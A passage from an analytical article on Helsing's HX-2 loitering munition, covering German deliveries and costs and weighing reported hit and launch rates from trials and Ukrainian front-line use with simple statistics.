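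### Deliveries to Panzerbrigade 45

Panzerbrigade 45 is due to be the first German unit with the new drones. The army commissioned the brigade's last units on 19 November 2026 and wants it fully operational in Lithuania by the end of 2027, Großwald reports. Defense News reported that the brigade would get its loitering munitions in 2027.

In February, Großwald expected the first deliveries in early 2027. By November, the procurement office expected them, along with troop training, before the end of 2026, according to Höller. This timing is compatible with the ban on series orders if the office expects to finish qualification within weeks, or if the first drones come from the batch already ordered for tests. The second explanation seems more likely, since the ministry wanted training to start before testing was over.

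DroneXL reports that Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, plans six units to operate the drones, with a first battery of 60 to 150 soldiers operational by 2027 and five more by 2029. DroneXL does not say whether the first battery will go to Lithuania.

Helsing's delivery schedule is not public, but its competitor STARK (2026) says its own framework provides for several thousand drones within two years of successful qualification. If Helsing had the same two years to deliver 4,300 HX-2s, it would need to deliver about 180 a month. RF-1 could do that even at 450 a month, the lower capacity Brünjes gave in 2025. German orders on this scale would leave most of Helsing's claimed capacity free for Ukraine or other buyers.

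### What an HX-2 costs

Dividing €270 million by 4,300 gives about €63,000 per German HX-2. That is about three and a half times the price of around €17,500 given in a New York Times report relayed by Asia Business Daily, but the two figures measure different things.

The German contracts also cover training equipment, peripheral systems and documentation, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* (2026). Page reports that they contain "innovation clauses" that require the makers to keep supplying upgraded versions. The German modifications may also add to the cost. On the Ukrainian side, Scherf has said that Helsing makes no profit, and it is unclear whether the €17,500 figure includes the warhead or a share of the launcher and ground station.

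At €17,500 each, 4,300 drones would cost about €75 million, leaving €195 million, or some €45,000 per drone, for everything else in the German contract. This is a lot for training equipment and paperwork, so the German drone probably costs more than €17,500. It is impossible to work out how much more without a breakdown of the contract, and the whole calculation depends on the reported figure of 4,300.

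A large war stock, such as the 120,000 HX-2s in Brünjes's estimate, would cost €2.1 billion at €17,500 each and about €7.5 billion at the German average price. Even the lower total is more than twice what the budget committee currently allows Germany to spend with Helsing.

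## How the HX-2 has performed in trials and in combat

Reported success rates for the HX-2 range from 25% to 100%, partly because some people counted launches while others counted hits or completed missions. The rates also cover different versions of the drone, some flown on firing ranges and some at the front. Neither Ukraine nor Germany has published a full record of the drone's flights.

### Early doubts about the HF-1

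In April 2025, when Helsing's drone at the front was still the HF-1, Bloomberg published an investigation into the company's prices and software. The critics included former employees, investors and military experts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Helsing (company)*. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* attributes the main complaint to a Ukrainian soldier, Oleksandr Karpiuk, who put the HF-1's price at €16,700 and said a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. Helsing's partner Terminal Autonomy had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If Karpiuk's price for the HF-1 was right, almost 90% of it was for what Helsing added. Ukrainian soldiers also complained that Helsing's software worked less well than the software on much cheaper drones.

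Brünjes called the criticism unfounded. He denied that the HF-1 cost that much but would not give a price. He also said that drones with Helsing's software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times what the drones cost. That figure is a maximum, so it could be true even if most of the drones missed. Helsing added that it knew of drones that had lost their video link and still destroyed their targets, which the software is designed to make possible.

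Some Ukrainians were more positive. Maksym Sheremet, founder of the Kyiv drone laboratory Dronarnia, told Bloomberg that Altra had problems but was working very well and could hit targets up to 75 km away. Karpiuk also seems to have become more positive. In 2026, a senior sergeant of the same name told DW that the HF-1 had done poorly at first, but that Helsing had acted on soldiers' feedback and the drone had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. He did not say how many flights this covered. If he is the same man, his earlier criticism suggests he was not trying to flatter Helsing.

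### High scores in military trials

Helsing said in a January 2026 statement that the HX-2 had scored hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) relays press reports of the German test, a secret comparison of drones at Munster. *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025) gives the number of launches in Kenya, and Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* relays the Financial Times' count of targets hit in a British demonstration.

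Helsing has since reported two more results, one from an American exercise and one from a European trial in Portugal. Axios published the exercise figures in *U.S. troops test German-made Helsing attack drones in Europe* (2026), and Litnarovych repeats them in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. Helsing gave the trial result to Janes.

| Date | Trial | HX-2 flights | Reported result | Source |
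|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | German comparison, Munster | 17 | 17 hits | Kohanets and Frolova |
| October 2025 | British exercise Haraka Storm, Kenya | 15 | 5 targets hit, probably in the same exercise | Molinelli, Jalopnik |
| May 2026 | US exercise Flytrap, Lithuania | 17 | 15 hits, 2 near-misses | Litnarovych |
| September–October 2026 | European Defence Agency trial, Portugal | Not disclosed | "100% strike rate" | Rozouvan |

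The Kenyan figures, five hits in 15 flights, are hard to reconcile with a hit rate near 100%. But the exercise also tested Altra's reconnaissance software, so some flights may not have been meant to end in a strike, or the Financial Times may have counted only part of the trial. The trial did show that soldiers could use the HX-2 without the company's specialists flying it. Helsing staff carried out the first launch, and soldiers of a Scottish battalion carried out the other 14. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* describes heat of 35°C and torrential rain, so the conditions were also difficult.

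According to Kohanets and Frolova, General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's most senior soldier, said in December 2025 that the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus had a more than 90% probability of destroying a target. This is the nearest thing to an official German figure, but because it covers both drones, it does not separately confirm the 17 hits at Munster.

At Flytrap the HX-2 hit 88% of the time. A near-miss would probably have left a tank intact, because a shaped charge has to detonate against the armour. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said soldiers had also used the drone for reconnaissance because it could find and track targets and fly despite jamming. Helsing's engineers were present, and a company representative confirmed the results to Litnarovych's outlet.

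Helsing says the drones hit moving targets in Portugal without satellite navigation, even during the final approach. If this account is accurate, it is good evidence for the camera navigation. However, Helsing described jamming only of satellite signals, and the HX-2's weaker point is its radio link.

Trials also leave out most of what an enemy does. Ukraine's general staff counted 7,947 Russian Lancet and Molniya strike drones in the week to 4 November 2026 and said its forces had stopped 7,225, almost 91%, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). These are Ukrainian claims about Russian drones, and the Molniya is much simpler than the HX-2, so the HX-2 might be stopped less often. But a drone that hits every target in trials could still have a low hit rate against defences like these.

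### Failed launches with the 14th Regiment

Only 25% of HX-2s launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. This figure, the lowest of those available, comes from a German defence ministry presentation of 20 November 2025, which Bloomberg used in its report of a pause in orders. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the test findings. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. The accounts of Bloomberg's report omit the number of attempts, so 25% could mean one successful launch in four attempts or ten in forty.

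According to the presentation, the drones also lacked software. Helsing was supposed to supply AI for navigating to the target, acquiring it visually and guiding the final dive. Espreso reports that the drones did not have all three functions, whereas Kyiv Post reports that they lacked all the components needed for them. Fiorenza reported that Ukraine planned to leave automatic target recognition off. That plan could explain why visual target acquisition was not in use, but not why navigation or final guidance would be missing.

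If those two functions were missing, the regiment was testing an HX-2 without its main advantages over a cheaper piloted drone. Such a test would provide little evidence of how well the software works, but it would show that Helsing had sent drones to the front before they could do what the company advertised.

Sources told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators. Espreso puts the number of sources for this claim at five, while Kutielieva and Balachuk put it at three in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*.

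The ministry's leadership had not approved the presentation. The ministry said such tests let companies try their systems under various conditions. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that many HX-2s failed at take-off. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", but said it was too early to draw conclusions about performance at the front.

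Helsing's denial is hard to accept in full, because soldiers who like the drone have described similar trouble. In the UNITED24 film that DraftIDF summarises, members of Ukraine's 59th Brigade attributed some failed attacks to faulty catapult launches and mentioned occasional manufacturing defects in propellers and launch mechanisms. Their accounts make a launch problem likely, but not one severe enough to stop three drones in four. A catapult is easier to repair than a guidance system, so a bad launch rate in late 2025 is weak evidence about the drones Helsing delivers now.

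### Five hits in 14 flights

The HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases (36%), according to a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry and reported by the German newspaper Die Welt. Militarnyi reports that the failures were mostly technical and had little to do with Russian air defence. Politico saw the same figures in internal ministry information. Its article, reprinted by ECCI as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), lists unstable video, limits in finding targets and inflexible sensors.

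Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes some drone losses to one of these faults, a fixed camera without zoom that forced operators to fly dangerously close to a target to identify it. Defence24 also blames Russian jamming for the low hit rate, which conflicts with Politico's account. The two explanations may overlap, since a crew that loses its video feed cannot always tell whether the transmitter is weak or jammed.

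Officials and company representatives replied that the figures described an earlier configuration. Politico could not establish whether Germany was buying the same variant, and Helsing declined to say. Two officials told Politico that the ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account in its own purchase.

Helsing also objected to the size of the sample. It told Politico that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. This can be tested with a confidence interval, a range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives the interval as

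(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of flights, p is the share that hit, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 14 and p = 5/14, the result is 0.388 ± 0.224, or about 16% to 61%. An HX-2 that hits one time in five and an HX-2 that hits three times in five could both plausibly have produced five hits in 14.

Helsing is right that 14 flights are too few to determine the HX-2's hit rate. But they are enough to show that the drone was not performing at the front as it had in trials, because luck alone is a very poor explanation for the difference. If its true hit rate had been 90%, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 would have been about one in 800,000. The 17 hits out of 17 at Munster give an interval of 82% to 100%, which does not overlap with the interval for the Ukrainian flights.

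The calculation assumes that the 14 flights were independent. If one faulty batch or one inexperienced crew spoiled several of them, the real uncertainty is greater. The flights would still be poor evidence for near-perfect performance at the front, but the problem might have been quick to fix.

Helsing has also applied its objection inconsistently. It called the hit rate of the first flights encouraging and cited the front-line tests as a success, although the sample was just as small. The Munster trial had only three more flights than the Ukrainian document covers.

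A hit rate of 36%, or five hits in 14, may be acceptable for a weapon in combat. Early in the war, most drones had effective hit rates as low as 10%, according to Espreso's summary of Bloomberg. hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25% effective hits in combat from the models it is buying. The HX-2's rate is above that, but its uncertainty interval extends below 25%, so the Ukrainian flights do not prove that the drone meets the German expectation.

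### Why the two rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the 25% launch rate by the 36% hit rate gives 9%, but this is the share of HX-2s that reach their targets only if the 36% describes drones that had taken off in the same tests. The reports do not establish this. The 14 cases may already include failed launches, which multiplying would count twice.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Getting 14 drones into the air at a launch rate of 25% would mean about 56 attempts, more than the "low double-digit" number of drones Helsing said had flown at the front. Helsing may have left out drones that never took off, but more likely the two rates come from different tests or different ways of counting.

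A failed launch does not always use up a drone. When a DW reporter joined a crew near Pokrovsk in March 2026, an HX-2's motor failed to start on the first attempt, but the same drone took off on the second. The launch rate in this case depends on what is counted, at 50% of attempts but 100% of drones.

### What crews and Helsing reported later

The crew DW visited aborted its HX-2 flight when clouds made navigation difficult. On its next deployment, without the reporter, it hit a truck. The soldiers showed DW a reconnaissance drone's video of the strike and credited the better weather for the hit. The crew had therefore scored one hit from one attack, two flights or, if the second drone took off on the first try, three launch attempts.

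The soldiers told DW of several other shortcomings that they did not want to make public, and said they were in touch with Helsing through a support chat. They still valued the drone. The commander, Black, said its speed and agility made it harder to shoot down. The senior sergeant, Karpiuk, said he would keep working with it and knew of no comparable Russian model. This is one crew's opinion, but their openness about the drone's failures makes their support for it more credible.

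The soldiers in the UNITED24 film said that about 80% of launched HX-2s hit their targets, a much better figure than the Ukrainian document's. They also reported destroying a Russian multiple rocket launcher far from its firing position. They blamed part of the remaining 20% on faulty launches, so they seem to have counted at least some drones that never got properly into the air. The film comes from a state-owned outlet with good reason to show a donor's weapon at its best, and DraftIDF doesn't give the number of flights.

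In July 2026 Scherf told the New York Times that about 70% of "our drones" in Ukraine had completed their missions, Asia Business Daily reported. He did not limit the figure to the HX-2, and Helsing had delivered some 2,000 HF-1s by then, so it may be an average of two very different success rates.

A mission may count as "completed" even if the drone hit nothing. American soldiers at Flytrap used the HX-2 for reconnaissance, which requires no attack. A hit may also not be a military success. Black said the HX-2 could not distinguish wrecked vehicles from intact ones, so a crew could record a direct hit on a truck that was already destroyed.

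Raising the HX-2's hit rate from 36% to 70% would give an army nearly as many extra hits as doubling a plant's output. At 36%, 1,000 drones produce about 360 hits, and at the reported price of €17,500 per drone, each hit costs roughly €49,000. At 70%, the same number produce 700 hits at €25,000 each. Helsing could achieve some of that improvement with a software update.

If Ukrainian forces really flew the thousands of HX-2 missions that Rozouvan's industry source described, the sample should have been large enough by October 2026 to settle how well the drone performs. In March, UNITED24 Media reported Russian complaints that HX-2s were hunting targets deep behind the front, which is also some sign of wider use.

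If the source is right, Helsing's argument about small numbers no longer holds, because a thousand recorded flights would be enough to estimate a hit rate of around 70% to within about three percentage points. At the end of April, DW asked Helsing for the HX-2's current hit rate and received no answer. The company may have promised Ukraine to keep such data secret, but in that case outsiders have little reason to rely on the rates it publishes.

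### The live-fire trials at Meppen

The HX-2's most formal test so far took place in the week of 9 November 2026, when the Bundeswehr fired it with live warheads at its weapons test centre in Meppen. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) carries the military's announcement. The drone had to hit specified targets reliably, and its warhead had to detonate properly and have the intended effect. Großwald reports that the targets were hard targets.

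The procurement office said that the HX-2 had passed but, as Höller noted, did not disclose how many drones were fired or how many hit their targets. The announcement also gives no pass mark. A rate of 8 hits in 10 and one of 20 in 20 might both count as reliable, so the result cannot confirm or refute Helsing's claim of a hit rate of nearly 100%.

The German army probably learned most from the Meppen trials about the warhead, which the reports from Ukraine barely cover. The trials concentrated on the attack, from the approach to the explosion. Most of the problems reported in Ukraine arose earlier, when crews launched the drone, tried to keep a stable picture or searched for a target. A drone could pass at Meppen and still have all of these problems, so the rest of the qualification that Germany requires before it buys series-produced drones will have to cover them.

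Soldiers of Panzerbrigade 45 took the drones to Lithuania soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026) reported that the army's first tactical tests began there on 22 November. Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) describes an exercise with two opposing sides. InternetUA's *Зі штучним інтелектом. Німецька армія випробовувала у Литві два нові види безпілотників-камікадзе* (2026) reports that HX-2s with inert warheads hit tank targets while the head of the army, Freuding, watched. The opposing side made the exercise more like combat than Meppen was, but hits at a demonstration for the army's commander are weak evidence of how often the drone would miss in a war.
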